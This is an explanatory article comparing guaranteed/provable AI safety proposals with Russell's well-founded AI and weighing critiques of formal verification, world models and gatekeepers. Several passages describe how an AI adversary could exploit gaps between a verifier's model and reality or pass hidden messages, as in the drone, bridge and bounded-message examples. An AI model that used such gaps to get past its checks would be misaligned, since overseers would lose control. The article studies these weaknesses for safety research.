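# Critiques of provable AI safety and how far they apply to well-founded AI

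## Provable safety and well-founded AI: what each proposes

Provable AI safety is the idea that developers of an advanced AI system should show by mathematical proof, as well as testing, that the system will stay within stated limits. It borrows from a branch of computer science that has produced proofs about chips, operating systems and other software for decades. Since 2023, several research groups have proposed extending such proofs to AI systems that match or exceed human abilities. Critics reply that a proof relies on exact descriptions, and that nobody can exactly describe the laboratories, power grids and human societies where the harms people fear from AI would happen.

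Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, has made a related proposal called well-founded AI. He would build AI systems from components with defined meaning, so that engineers can work out what the whole will do from what the parts do. The alternative he wants to avoid is trying to make a finished system safe when nobody understands it. Most of the criticism has addressed proposals to check an AI from outside. How much of it also applies to well-founded AI depends on the details of each proposal.

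### Formal verification

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a precisely described system has a precisely stated property. For example, a tester checks a program that sorts numbers by running it on many lists and looking at the results. Someone who verifies the program proves that for every possible list, including those no tester would think to try, the output is in ascending order and contains the same numbers as the input. The proof guarantees only the stated property. If the engineer forgets to require that the output contain the same numbers, a program that always returns an empty list will pass.

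Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, describes formal verification as the study of how to derive guarantees by deduction from fully specified rules and symbols. Software and chip designs suit it because they consist of rules and symbols. By 2000 engineers routinely used automatic provers to check chip designs. Larger systems have needed far more labour. The physicist Max Tegmark and the AI researcher Steve Omohundro strongly support the method. In *Provably Safe Systems* (2023), they cite seL4, the verified core of an operating system, and attribute its verification to "gargantuan effort".

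Finding a proof is usually much harder than checking one. The number of candidate proofs grows exponentially with their length, so the search can be hopeless for a person and hard for a machine. Tegmark and Omohundro cite a checker for the proof system MetaMath that is only 300 lines of Python and whose running time is proportional to the length of the proof. The proposals for AI rely on this difference. People do not have to trust the source of a proof as long as they trust the checker and understand the statement being proved. An AI of unknown intentions could do the searching, because a faulty proof would fail the check.

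### Provably safe systems

Tegmark (MIT) and Omohundro (Beneficial AI Research) published their proposal in September 2023. They want AI, hardware and infrastructure to run only with machine-checked proofs of safety. They argue that an AI that matches or surpasses the best human hackers will find any weakness a system has, so designers should aim for systems that provably have none.

Tegmark and Omohundro propose that programs take the form of proof-carrying code, which George Necula introduced in the 1990s. Such a program comes with a formal proof that running it satisfies a given specification, and the receiving machine checks the proof before running the program. Provably compliant hardware would run only such programs. Under what Tegmark and Omohundro call provable contracts, secure hardware inside a drone, a chip factory or a DNA synthesiser would also check each physical action against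 formal rules before carrying it out. Further rules would govern how people may change the contracts, for example by a defined voting procedure.

They illustrate the scheme with a terrorist group that wants an AI to design a virus, a laboratory to make it and drones to spread it. Under the scheme, the design software would need a proof that its output was safe, the data centre would run only certified programs, and the synthesis machine and the drones would each need their own proofs before operating.

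Tegmark and Omohundro expect that deployed proof-carrying code "will generally not be neural networks", because the inner workings of language models look too messy to verify. Neural networks would be used to discover algorithms. They see learning as the strength of these networks, because training can improve millions of numerical parameters in small steps, which nobody can do with lines of ordinary code. Once training has found a good algorithm, conventional software could run it just as efficiently. An AI could write that software directly, or automated tools could extract the algorithm from the trained network through mechanistic interpretability, the study of how such networks produce their outputs.

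Tegmark and Omohundro call this "the only path to controllable AGI" (artificial general intelligence) in the title of their paper. They base the word "only" on Gödel's completeness theorem, which states that if a sentence holds in every model of a set of axioms, it can be proved from those axioms. Because a computer has finitely many states, they infer that if a safety property has no proof, there must be a way to violate it, which a sufficiently capable adversary may find. The inference holds for a finite machine that the axioms describe completely, but it is weaker when the property concerns the machine's surroundings. In that case, the lack of a proof shows only that a violation occurs in some world that fits the axioms, and sparse axioms fit many worlds that are nothing like the real one.

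Authors differ in how much certainty they mean by "provable". In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark wants safety to be provable in a strong sense, meaning that the laws of physics rule out the harm. Most of the later proposals require less certainty than this.

### Guaranteed safe AI

In May 2024, Tegmark, Omohundro and fifteen other researchers, including Russell, set out a broader programme in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024). They use the name guaranteed safe AI (GS AI) for a family of approaches that derive a quantitative safety guarantee from a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The world model is a mathematical description of how the AI's actions affect its surroundings. The safety specification is a mathematical statement of which effects are acceptable. The verifier is the procedure that certifies that the AI meets the specification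 relative to the world model.

The formal definition, number 3.1 in the paper, permits a single world model and specification, or a set of them, or a probability distribution over them. It then sets these conditions:

- The specification encodes society's criteria for acceptable risk, which people should ideally settle by collective deliberation.
- The verifier supplies a quantitative guarantee that the AI system satisfies the specification with respect to the world model. A proof certificate qualifies, and so does a bound on a probability, or a guarantee that holds only as computation grows without limit.
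- The world model covers all future effects of the AI and its environment that bear on the specification, and where feasible it overapproximates them conservatively.

A sound overapproximation is a model that allows everything the real system can do, and possibly more, so anything safe in the model is also safe in reality. A crude example is a model of traffic in which every other car can brake at any moment. Real drivers seldom brake without reason, but a self-driving car that is safe in this model is also safe when real cars brake suddenly.

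One common form of the guarantee is short enough to write down. Let *W* be the set of world models under consideration, *S* the specification, *A* the AI system and δ a small tolerance. The verifier then has to establish that

for every *w* in *W*, P(*A* violates *S* in *w*) ≤ δ.

A classical proof of safety is the case in which δ is zero. Dalrymple and colleagues also accept weaker forms, down to an estimated bound that becomes reliable only as computation increases, but they do not accept testing alone. They rank verifiers from level 0 (no quantitative guarantee) to level 10 (a proof that people can read). They place automated red-teaming, in which a tool searches for inputs that make the system fail, at level 4, and hold that strong guarantees begin at level 8.

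The inequality does not refer to the actual world. If *W* contains no accurate description of it, the AI can still cause harm even when the verifier makes no errors. The guarantee is therefore conditional on its stated assumptions about the world and the machine. Dalrymple and colleagues see this as a merit, since regulators and the public can inspect and dispute assumptions that developers have written down. Much of the criticism concerns whether anyone can write them down well enough.

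One of the paper's examples, screening orders for synthetic DNA, shows how much the world model may have to cover. The specification requires the system to reject sequences that could be used to make pathogens or toxins and to accept sequences with beneficial uses. The AI is a "bioengineering agent" that judges whether the risk from a given sequence stays below a set bound. The world model, which the paper describes in half a line, represents the relationship between molecular structure and disease.

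GS AI does not restrict how developers produce the AI at its centre. It may be a large neural network that nobody can interpret, provided that its outputs pass the verifier before they take effect. In practice this requires a gatekeeper, a simple trusted checker that lets an output take effect only if its proof of safety is valid. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA, 2024) used the word more ambitiously when it announced its Safeguarded AI research programme. That gatekeeper was itself to be an AI that would understand and reduce the risks of other AI agents, for instance in balancing an electricity grid. Such a gatekeeper is harder to trust than a checker of 300 lines, because it raises again some of the questions that it was supposed to settle.

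### Well-founded AI

Russell defined well-founded AI in written testimony for a US Senate hearing on 25 July 2023, some weeks before Tegmark and Omohundro published. *Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing* (Russell, 2023) describes it as systems that build on "a rigorous, decomposable semantic substrate" and that allow people to derive the properties of the whole agent from well-defined components and how they combine. "Semantic" means that each element has a stated meaning, as a sentence of logic or a statement of probability does. "Decomposable" means that an engineer can study the pieces separately.

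Russell writes in his testimony that until about a decade earlier, AI researchers worked much like aeronautical engineers. They broke intelligence down into parts, understood each part mathematically and put the parts together, and they could usually predict whether a design change would improve performance. With deep learning, researchers instead train one large network end to end, and its principles of operation remain unknown. Well-founded AI would return to the older approach, but with better tools. It is a type of model-based semantic AI, a class that includes all systems that act by reasoning over explicit models whose elements have stated meanings.

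Russell, in the 2023 slides *Safe AI*, gives a fuller description in four parts. A well-founded system

- builds on a semantic substrate of the kind just described, for example a probabilistic programming language;
- derives the properties of the whole agent from its components and their composition;
- rests on a foundation of verified software;
- operates in a secure digital ecosystem, where software carries proofs of safety, hardware runs only certified software, and software runs only on hardware that checks.

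Russell's demands for verified software and a secure ecosystem closely match Tegmark and Omohundro's, but he also requires the agent itself to have parts with meaning. In *Community Perspective*, an interview with Schmidt Sciences, the funder of his research fellowship, he says that "well-founded" means that people can understand rigorously how the system works, what it knows, what it wants and what it will do. His working hypothesis is that a general-purpose AI has to know things and reason with that knowledge. Schmidt Sciences' *Stuart Russell*, a summary of the project, gives the example of the LIGO observatory, which detects gravitational waves. Its inventors had to know physics because there were no earlier observatories of the kind to learn from.

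Such a system could still include neural networks. In the talk *AI: What If We Succeed?*, Russell (2024) mentions "neuro symbolic" as another name for the technologies he has in mind, which suggests a mixture of learned and explicit parts. He does not specify how much of the system can be learned before an engineer can no longer derive its overall behaviour. He also told the Senate that approaches to safety by design were still less well developed than the methods companies use to patch their models.

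Russell distinguishes well-founded AI from other lines of research that he also supports. One is the assistance game, a formal problem in which a machine must serve human preferences that it has to learn. Another is the formal oracle, an AI that works on problems in logic or probability and can only choose among the steps that the rules of inference allow. A poor choice wastes time but cannot produce a conclusion that doesn't follow from the premises, so the component that chooses could even be an opaque neural network. In a well-founded agent, the knowledge and goals must also be understandable. Russell expects oracles to be fairly easy to prove safe and still of great economic value, and he suggests them as an alternative if AI would otherwise have to be shut down.

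### What "understood semantics" means: the login program

Russell's slides give a short probabilistic program as an example of a component with defined meaning. It concerns the Sybil attack, in which one dishonest person opens many accounts on a website and uses them to recommend one another. The program makes random choices, so it defines a probability distribution over possible worlds, which a user can update on evidence.

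The program sets up an imaginary website in a few lines. The number of people is 10 raised to a random power centred on 3, so the median is a thousand, and a hundred or ten thousand would not be surprising. A share *H* of them is honest, where *H* is random with an average of 20/21, or about 95%. An honest person owns exactly one login, while a dishonest person owns a random number of logins, with a median of a hundred. Any two logins may have a transaction, with a probability that depends on whether the same person owns both. After a transaction, one login may recommend the other. The probability of this is 0.99 if they have the same owner; otherwise it depends on whether each of the two owners is honest.

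Each run of the program produces one such website, with its owners, transactions and recommendations. Many runs produce a range of websites, some common and some rare. Inference means computing what a probabilistic model implies given some observed facts. In principle, this can be done by keeping only the imaginary websites that agree with those facts and counting how often another statement is true among them.

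Take two logins that have just had a transaction. Suppose that the probability of a shared, dishonest owner stands at 0.001 at this point, and that logins with different owners recommend each other with probability 0.01. Both numbers are assumptions for the sake of the example; only the 0.99 comes from Russell's slide. Now one login recommends the other. By Bayes' rule,

P(same owner | recommendation) = (0.99 × 0.001) / (0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 0.999) = 0.00099 / 0.01098 ≈ 0.09.

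In whole numbers, 100 of every 100,000 such pairs of logins have a shared owner, and 99 of those produce a recommendation. The other 99,900 pairs have different owners and produce 999 recommendations. So 99 of the 1,098 recommendations, or about 9%, come from pairs with a shared owner. The evidence has raised the probability about ninetyfold, from 0.1%, but a shared owner is still unlikely.

The programmer described how honest and dishonest people behave, and the suspicion of a Sybil attack was inferred from that description without anyone writing a rule to detect one. Every number in the description also has a meaning that a person can dispute. An analyst who doubts the 0.99 can collect data on known fraudsters and correct it, and can predict which conclusions will change and in which direction. Nobody can check and correct a single parameter of a large neural network in this way.

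The example also shows, on a small scale, how a property of the agent can follow from its parts. Suppose the website suspends a pair of logins only when the probability of shared ownership exceeds 50%. Then one recommendation can never lead to the suspension of a pair whose probability starts at 0.001 or below, because it cannot raise that probability above roughly 9%. This is a theorem about the agent and needs no testing, but it does not establish whether honest strangers really recommend each other 1% of the time.

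### Where the explicit model sits

A GS AI system could also use the login program, but it would be structured differently. Suppose the website uses a large neural network to propose suspensions. Under GS AI, the network may remain opaque. The login program acts as the world model, and the specification forbids any suspension unless the probability of shared ownership exceeds 50%. If the network proposes to suspend the pair above after one recommendation, no valid proof can show that the specification permits this, so the gatekeeper blocks the proposal. A well-founded system has no separate network to restrain. The agent runs inference on the login program, calculates a 9% probability of shared ownership and leaves the accounts alone.

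GS AI uses an explicit model outside the AI to check it, whereas a well-founded AI reasons with the explicit model itself. An opaque network under GS AI can therefore use patterns missing from the world model when it decides what to propose, although it cannot use them to get a proposal past the gatekeeper. A well-founded agent can use only what its own model can express. This contrast is an inference from the two definitions and does not appear in Russell's testimony or the GS AI paper.

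Dalrymple and colleagues give a reason for keeping the model outside when they compare GS AI with extracting an understandable decision procedure from a black box. They observe that the rules of chess are far simpler than any procedure that plays chess well. An interpretable model of a domain may therefore be much easier to obtain than an interpretable agent that performs well in it, though they regard this as an empirical question. Well-founded AI takes on only part of that harder task, because an agent can combine simple rules with a general method of searching through possible futures. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the world champion at the board game Go, worked in roughly this way. In his testimony, Russell describes it as a traditional game-playing system that explores a tree of future moves. He adds that it relied on deep neural networks to choose which branches to explore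 and to judge the resulting positions, so much of its skill was in parts that nobody could read.

The two camps overlap in people and in methods. Russell co-authored the GS AI paper, which lists a 2022 work of his among the central examples of the family. Sanjit Seshia, another co-author, works with him on the well-founded AI project. Dalrymple and colleagues call probabilistic programs a promising way to write world models, and Tegmark and Omohundro list verifying such programs among their open problems. The GS AI paper also covers systems that do their own reasoning over an explicit model. An automated planner, for example, can count as "self-verifying" if it only produces plans that satisfy the specification. A well-founded agent could thus qualify as GS AI if someone supplied a specification and a proof, but GS AI also admits opaque networks behind a gatekeeper, which could never qualify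 as well-founded.

### The debate since 2023

The proposals and the objections appeared within about fifteen months of each other. Russell testified in July 2023, and Tegmark and Omohundro's paper followed that September. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024) then set out the thesis of the ARIA programme, and the GS AI paper came in May 2024. In July, two of its co-authors, Goldhaber and Omohundro (2024), described the original proposal in *Provably Safe AI* as one GS AI strategy among several.

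In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (20 August 2024), Dickson argues that engineers have understood the practical limits of formal verification for decades, and he is puzzled that leading advocates have mostly dismissed these limits. He concludes that readers should be extremely sceptical of claims that these methods will give strong guarantees against major AI threats in the near term.

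On 23 October 2024, the AI safety organisation FAR.AI published *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk by Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains the widely used software-testing tool Hypothesis and whom the GS AI paper thanks for his feedback. He supports formal verification as one of several approaches but thinks many papers claim too much for it. Hatfield-Dodds (2024) argues that even small AI models have far too many parameters for verification tools, that a world model only shifts the problem to whether the model matches reality, and that verified software written by AI is no substitute for work on AI safety. GS AI can answer the point about parameters, since it asks for proofs about outputs and lets the network stay opaque. The point about world models challenges a central part of the proposal. Nora Ammann, a co-author of the GS AI paper, published a reply in early 2025.

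ARIA's programme has since changed direction. In an interview of 28 November, ARIA (2025) explained that it had stopped looking for a team to develop the machine-learning side of the gatekeeper workflow because its leaders had come to expect that many of the necessary capabilities would soon arrive without ARIA's help. In May 2026 Ammann, by then the programme's director, set out a new thesis in the second version of *Safeguarded AI*. She reports that ARIA has moved £18 million from the machine-learning work into tools for mathematical modelling and verification. She also judges that timely international agreement on deploying powerful AI only through gatekeepers has become less likely. Neither reason is one of the technical objections that Dickson and Hatfield-Dodds raised. The programme still funds formal verification, which it will apply first to cybersecurity, and runs until the end of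 2027.

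## Whether the physical world can be modelled well enough

A GS AI guarantee holds relative to a world model, so the approach works only if someone can write a good enough model. Dickson doubts that anyone can do this for the threats people fear most. He argues that proofs apply to symbols, not physical things, that the serious threats are too complex to model, and that nobody can measure the starting conditions such a model would need.

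### Dickson's case

Dickson's first example is a successful use of formal verification. Engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory used a tool called PropCheck on the computer system that helped the Perseverance rover land on Mars in 2021. Simulation can only sample the states a design might reach, but PropCheck explores all of them, so the engineers could rule out design errors for every legal input. They proved nothing about the descent itself, or about what would happen if a transistor failed. Dickson also cites an analysis in which software accounts for about 20% of the failure risk of Mars missions, roughly half of which have failed. On those figures, perfect software would cut the risk of losing a mission from about 50% to about 40%.

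Self-driving cars are a closer comparison, because they rely on machine learning and people's lives depend on them. Learned components interpret noisy sensor readings, and the planning software acts on the uncertain result. Designers often cannot say how many other road users will be near the car, let alone what they will do. Formal methods help to check the car's plans against its approximate model of the road, but no car comes with a proof that it will not crash. Dickson adds that a proof that a drone cannot crash would be worth a lot of money even if nobody were worried about advanced AI, so if such proofs were practical, well-known examples should already exist.

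In the online discussion of Dickson's essay, one participant offered ACAS X, a system that helps aircraft avoid collisions, as a possible example. Researchers published a formal verification of it in 2015, and the proof does concern physical objects moving through space. Another participant pointed out that the proof assumes that the aircraft respond correctly to the system's advice and have no mechanical faults, and that the researchers used simulation to study many of the problems they uncovered. ACAS X is therefore evidence that people can prove useful things about a narrow physical situation if they can assume that everything around it works as expected.

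Dickson's main example of a threat too complex to model is harmful DNA. He argues that the only way to predict precisely what a new virus would do to a person is to simulate the virus and a complete human body over a number of years. A human body has an estimated 36 trillion cells. In 2022, researchers at the University of Illinois at Urbana-Champaign simulated one cell, and Dickson describes their simulation as perhaps the most advanced work of its kind at the time. It covered 20 minutes in the life of a "minimal" cell of about 2 billion atoms, which they chose because a human cell would have been harder to simulate.

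Faster computers will not close this gap soon. A year contains about 26,000 periods of 20 minutes, so simulating every cell of a body for one year would take nearly 10<sup>18</sup> times as much work as simulating one minimal cell for 20 minutes, even if human cells were as simple as the minimal cell and never interacted. If the amount that researchers could simulate doubled every year from 2022, reaching that point would take about 60 years.

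A perfect simulator would still need data about the body it was simulating. In 2024 scientists at Google mapped one cubic millimetre of human brain, about a millionth of the whole. The map contains roughly 57,000 cells and 150 million synapses (the connections between neurons) and takes up 1.4 petabytes, so a complete brain would take about 1.4 million petabytes at the same resolution. People have to correct errors in the map by hand, and had done so for only a few hundred cells. Viren Jain, one of the scientists, thought a map of an entire human brain unlikely in the next few decades. According to a footnote in the GS AI paper, which Dickson quotes, safety can depend on initial conditions that physics alone does not supply. He complains that the paper does not take this further, when collecting such data is often the hardest and most expensive part of building a model.

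Other threats would require modelling human minds as well as bodies. To prove that a chatbot's answer will not spread disinformation, a modeller would need to know who will receive it and what they will do with it, such as posting it on social media or putting it in a political speech. Checking each statement for truth would not be enough, because even a genuine photograph can mislead people when shown out of context.

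The difficulty arises even in purely digital systems. A participant in the same discussion, who favours proof-carrying code, asked how anyone could prove that a program will never trigger an unknown bug in somebody else's database server. It is feasible to prove that a program does what its author wants, because the author can annotate the code with the reasons why it works, but proving that it harms nothing else requires a description of everything else and all the ways it can break.

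### Sound overapproximation

Ammann (2025), in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, accepts that GS AI guarantees are about a model of the world and that no model matches the world perfectly. She argues that a model can be true without being exact and that a safety proof only needs it to be true, which is the idea behind sound overapproximation.

She starts by replacing exact predictions with limits. A model will almost certainly be wrong if it predicts a temperature of 43.2 degrees, but it may well be right if it predicts only that the temperature will stay below 50. The limit is much less informative, but it is enough if the safety specification forbids temperatures above 60.

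Limits also help when nobody knows the probabilities. A probabilistic model of the wind might assign a 1% probability to gusts above 10 metres per second. A nondeterministic model allows any wind speed up to 12 metres per second, without specifying how likely each speed is. The verifier must then show that the AI is safe at every permitted speed. Dalrymple and colleagues include this option in their formal definition of a world model, which takes a state *s* and an action *a* and returns a set *M*(*s*, *a*) of probability distributions over what happens next. An ordinary probabilistic model is the special case in which the set contains one distribution.

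Suppose that the real behaviour lies within *M*(*s*, *a*) for every state and action that can occur. Then the model allows the first real event, which leads to a new state, and it allows the next event from there, and so on. The verifier has therefore covered every real sequence of events. If the specification holds for all the sequences that the verifier covered, it holds in reality.

The model can also leave out detail. Ammann gives the example of a table-tennis robot that Google DeepMind trained in simulation. The contact between the ball and the soft rubber of the bat was the hardest part to simulate, but the developers represented it with three extra springs, which was accurate enough for the robot to beat most human players. Similarly, she says that calculating a limit, unlike making an exact forecast, requires only a range for the starting data, for example that a drone is between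 5 and 5.2 metres from a wall.

All this assumes that the real behaviour lies within the model's limits, which the verifier cannot establish. The evidence has to come from measurement or physics, and Hatfield-Dodds thinks GS AI has only moved the problem there. The table-tennis robot illustrates his point, because nobody has shown how far the three springs can depart from the behaviour of real rubber. Ammann acknowledges that the robot's model has no certified error bound and suggests runtime monitoring. The model is a useful simplification, but it is not a good example of a sound model.

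### A drone near a wall

The limits chosen for a model can determine whether a system can be proved safe. Suppose a drone hovers 5 metres from a wall. Under its specification, it must not touch the wall. When a gust pushes it towards the wall, it drifts at the speed of the wind for half a second before its controller corrects. The drift is the wind speed multiplied by 0.5 seconds, so the verifier can prove safety only if the model limits the wind to less than 10 metres per second.

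| Wind limit in the model | Strongest real gust | Drift in the model | Real drift | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 m/s | 3 m/s | 1.5 m | up to 1.5 m | Valid proof; the drone is safe |
| 12 m/s | 12 m/s | 6 m | up to 6 m | No proof; the drone may not fly there |
| 3 m/s | 12 m/s | 1.5 m | up to 6 m | Valid proof; the drone can hit the wall |

The proof in the last row is the same as the proof in the first, and a checker would accept both. The two cases differ in the weather, which the checker does not examine. A cautious engineer will therefore raise the wind limit, but at 12 metres per second the proof fails. With a much higher limit, the drone could not fly near anything. The guarantee would then be vacuous, meaning true but too weak to be useful, because the model allows so much that almost nothing can be proved.

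The engineer can also change the drone. If it keeps 7 metres from the wall, or corrects within 0.4 seconds (a drift of 4.8 metres), the proof works even with the cautious limit. Omohundro made this point in reply to Dickson, arguing that engineers can design systems that are easy to verify rather than having to verify whatever systems exist. Doing so reduces performance, since a drone that must stay 7 metres away may be of no use for inspecting the wall.

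An engineer may also accept a limit that is only very likely to hold. Dalrymple and colleagues give a formula for this case. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a system that is provably safe in the model for *n* steps is safe in reality with probability at least

(1 − ε)<sup>*n*</sup>.

Suppose the drone makes ten decisions a second, and the chance of a gust above the limit is at most one in a million at each decision. An hour of flight involves 36,000 decisions, and the formula guarantees safety with a probability of about 96%. Over 24 hours, or 864,000 decisions, the guaranteed probability falls to about 42%. The real chance of an accident may be much lower than these figures imply, but the proof cannot establish that. This gives some support to Dickson's view that guarantees about the physical world will cover only short periods. The proof also depends on the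 one-in-a-million figure, which is an estimate from weather records.

### Whether useful limits can be found

Hatfield-Dodds replied in a comment on Ammann's post that it is "risible" to claim that sound overapproximations can be both feasible and non-vacuous. He added that planning to monitor the system for surprises is an excellent idea, but would be pointless for anyone who really believed the guarantee. He regards the programme as vaporware and asks for a demonstration project. Another commenter thought this was unfair because the GS AI paper was less than a year old, and ARIA and others had only begun to fund projects that would test the idea.

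His remark about monitoring overstates the case, because a guarantee that depends on a wind limit is still useful if an instrument can warn when the wind exceeds it. His demand for a demonstration is harder to answer. A convincing demonstration would combine a physical setting that matters, limits that hold up against independent measurement, and a proof for a system that can still do its job. The table-tennis robot fails the second condition. ACAS X comes closer, but its proof depends on pilots and machines behaving as they should.

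Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety they would provide, from level 0 (none) to level 5 (a specification that must hold in every possible world). At level 1, the developers use a trained simulator that nobody can interpret. At level 3, human experts have fully audited a probabilistic model of causes and effects. Level 4 requires a proof that the model is a sound abstraction of the laws of physics. Dalrymple and colleagues note that engineers already write models by hand for aircraft controllers and self-driving cars. They concede that this may not be possible for systems that deal directly with human users, the world economy or fragile ecosystems, and that those models may have to come from machine learning. A learned model can be accurate on past data without being sound. The builders would therefore be least able to show that their limits hold in the domains that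 worry Dickson most.

People are the hardest thing to model. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that a model of human behaviour can be both interpretable and highly accurate, because such a model would itself amount to an artificial general intelligence. They propose to treat people nondeterministically, as the drone's model treats the wind. This can work on a road, because the laws of motion limit what a driver can do in the next second. It works badly for a chatbot, because if the model allows the reader to do anything with an answer, some permitted sequence of events ends in harm, and no answer is provably safe.

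One commenter asked Ammann for a sound overapproximation of human psychology. Another suggested assuming that no message shorter than some number *N* of bits can manipulate a person dangerously, and keeping the AI's messages below that length. Ammann's proposal for preventing hidden messages fits this idea. If the verifier also has to prove that a solution is the only correct one, the AI can only give that solution or decline, so its response conveys at most one bit. The second commenter admitted that nobody knows a good value for *N*. One bit is probably safe, but an ordinary email contains thousands, so a limit that most people would trust would rule out conversation.

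Ammann does not claim that GS AI can cover such cases. She recommends it for domains that scientists understand well and that chaotic dynamics do not dominate, such as electricity grids and supply chains. She considers it a poor fit for safe chatbots and for problems that depend on what individual people do, unless their actions average out, so she concedes Dickson's disinformation example. Hatfield-Dodds complained in his comment that advocates talk about closed, well-understood domains when someone questions feasibility, and about the dangers of general AI when they argue that the programme is important. He admitted that these are often different advocates.

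In response to the claim that the world is too complex to model, the GS AI paper (Dalrymple et al.) also argues that an AI dangerous enough to carry out complicated plans reliably must be able to predict the world, so sufficiently accurate models must be possible. This doesn't follow, because an attacker only needs to predict the results of one plan that works, and may choose the plan that is easiest to predict. A model good enough for that can exist even if there is no model that is right about every plan the AI might propose, which is what a verifier needs.

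Proponents also reply that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world. Even so, whether a proof deserves more trust than careful testing depends on how good its assumptions are, and writing them down in a model does not show how good they are.

### The dispute about DNA synthesis

Both sides have used DNA synthesis machines as a test case. Tegmark and Omohundro want proofs of safety from both the design software and the synthesis machine, and wrote of designs that are "provably safe for humans". Dickson took this to mean a proof about the effects of any given sequence, which is why he brought up simulating the whole body. Hatfield-Dodds understood it the same way and said it would require "a thousand years of progress in microbiology", since nobody knows what much of the DNA and RNA in the human body does.

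Omohundro rejects this reading in a comment on Ammann's post, where he says that he and Tegmark never proposed an automatic system to decide which sequences are safe. They had in mind that a biosafety board would draw up a list of approved sequences and the machine would make only those. The proof would show that nobody can get around this check, even by tampering with the hardware. The words "provably safe for humans" suggest more than that, so the critics had some reason for their interpretation. The narrower proposal avoids their objection, because comparing a sequence with a list is an operation on symbols and the proof involves no biology.

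An approved list is an extreme overapproximation, because it treats every unlisted sequence as dangerous. It is sound as long as the board makes no mistakes, which the proof does not establish. The list would also stop researchers from making anything new until the board had examined it, and much of the value of these machines lies in making new things. Dalrymple and colleagues mention the opposite arrangement, a machine that provably cannot make certain pathogens, as an easy early target. This leaves researchers free to make new sequences but offers no protection against a dangerous sequence that nobody has listed.

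Ammann proposes something between a list and a simulation of the body. She accepts that predicting the course of an illness would require impossible amounts of data and computation, but argues that showing that a virus cannot infect people would not. A test would only need to check whether any of the virus's proteins could help it enter a human cell, which involves only a tiny patch of the cell's surface. If none could, the virus would not be dangerous. The test is cautious, so it would also reject some helpful gene therapies. Ammann acknowledges that it is beyond current capabilities.

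The proposal greatly reduces the amount of biology in the model, so Dickson's figures about whole bodies do not count against it. It still requires a sound model of how proteins interact, because a single overlooked interaction would allow a valid proof that a dangerous virus is safe. It also covers only one kind of harm. Dickson pointed out that a sequence might do damage without being part of a virus, and the GS AI paper's specification includes toxic substances, which do not have to infect anyone. To be sound for harm in general, the test would need a further part for each of these routes and some assurance that the list was complete.

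None of these proposals involves proving that an arbitrary new sequence is harmless to people. Each involves proving a narrower claim, and the narrower the claim, the more safety depends on human judgement outside the proof.

### Whether known physics helps

Dickson wrote that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like complete sets of symbolic rules. In the discussion of the essay, Omohundro disagreed, at least about physics, citing the physicist Sean Carroll, who argues that the Standard Model of particle physics and general relativity together account for everything in ordinary human experience. Exceptions would require conditions such as those near a black hole, or energies above about 10<sup>11</sup> electronvolts. A chemical bond involves fewer than 10 electronvolts. On this view, the rules are known, and each engineering discipline uses approximations supported by experiments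 and more basic theory. Dalrymple and colleagues rely on the same argument for their level 4 models.

A sceptic in the discussion offered to bet against Carroll's claim. His stronger argument was that the claim would matter little even if true, because nobody can calculate everyday events from the basic equations. Someone who knew quantum field theory but had never seen water freeze could not work out the various forms of ice. Engineers choose different approximations for optical fibres, friction and semiconductors, use measurements to find out which ones work, and add safety margins for what they cannot model. A participant who had worked on molecular simulation defended Carroll, arguing that with unlimited computing power the known equations would give the right freezing point for water. He added that he probably agreed with the sceptic about formal verification.

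Someone else objected that even simple physical systems become unpredictable over time. Omohundro replied that a proof does not have to predict. His example was a weight on a spring, which obeys the equation *m* d²*x*/d*t*² = −*kx*, where *x* is the distance from the resting position, *m* the mass and *k* the stiffness of the spring. From this equation it follows that the total energy *E* = ½*mv*² + ½*kx*², where *v* is the velocity, never changes. The first term cannot be negative, so ½*kx*² can never exceed *E*, and therefore

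|*x*| ≤ √(2*E*/*k*).

With a stiffness of 200 newtons per metre and an energy of at most 1 joule, the weight always stays within 10 centimetres of its resting position. Proving this doesn't require knowing where the weight started or calculating where it will be at any moment. The limit still holds with friction, which only removes energy, but a push from outside can add energy and break it. So here too the proof depends on an assumption about the surroundings.

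The example shows that physics can supply limits that are both sound and useful. The other participant doubted that such neat limits exist for complex minds built from neural networks, and Omohundro agreed that intelligent systems are hard to predict in detail. He would rather constrain what they can do and prove that they stay within the constraints. Conservation laws can be used to calculate how far a weight can move or how much energy a machine can release, but they are little help in determining whether a molecule is toxic or whether a message will deceive its reader.

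Omohundro also pointed to the world's bridges, of which there are about five million. Many have stood for centuries because engineers follow tested design rules, and a computer could prove that a new design obeys those rules. The sceptic replied that the rules work because engineers want their bridges to stand, and that a designer who wanted a bridge to collapse could search for a design that satisfies every rule and still fails. Omohundro accepted that current engineering practice would probably not withstand powerful adversaries and called for more rigorous models. The exchange suggests that AI needs a higher standard than ordinary engineering, because a model that is accurate in normal use may be inadequate if the system proposing the designs is looking for the model's mistakes.

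### What carries over to well-founded AI

Neither Dickson nor Hatfield-Dodds discusses well-founded AI, so applying their objections to it is an inference from Russell's description. A well-founded agent needs models of the same wind, cells and people. However, it can reason with a model that is only probably correct, whereas a classical safety proof needs one that allows for everything that could happen.

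Suppose weather records suggest a 1 in 10,000 chance that a gust above 10 metres per second will push the drone into the wall during an inspection. A verifier that requires certainty must reject the flight. A well-founded agent can calculate the risk of a crash, weigh it against the value of the inspection and decide to fly. It can also postpone the flight on a windy day. Dickson's second and third challenges are somewhat weaker here, because an agent can use rough models and incomplete data as long as it represents its uncertainty honestly.

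In exchange, it gives up the assurance that the drone will not crash. At a risk of 1 in 10,000 per inspection, the chance of at least one crash over 10,000 inspections is about 63%. An adversary who can choose when the drone flies will choose gusty weather, so the average over ordinary days will be a poor guide to the risk. The figure of 1 in 10,000 also comes from the model. If the true risk is 1 in 100, the agent will crash a hundred times as often as it expects, even though its reasoning is correct. New observations may correct the figure, provided that the model can represent the truth.

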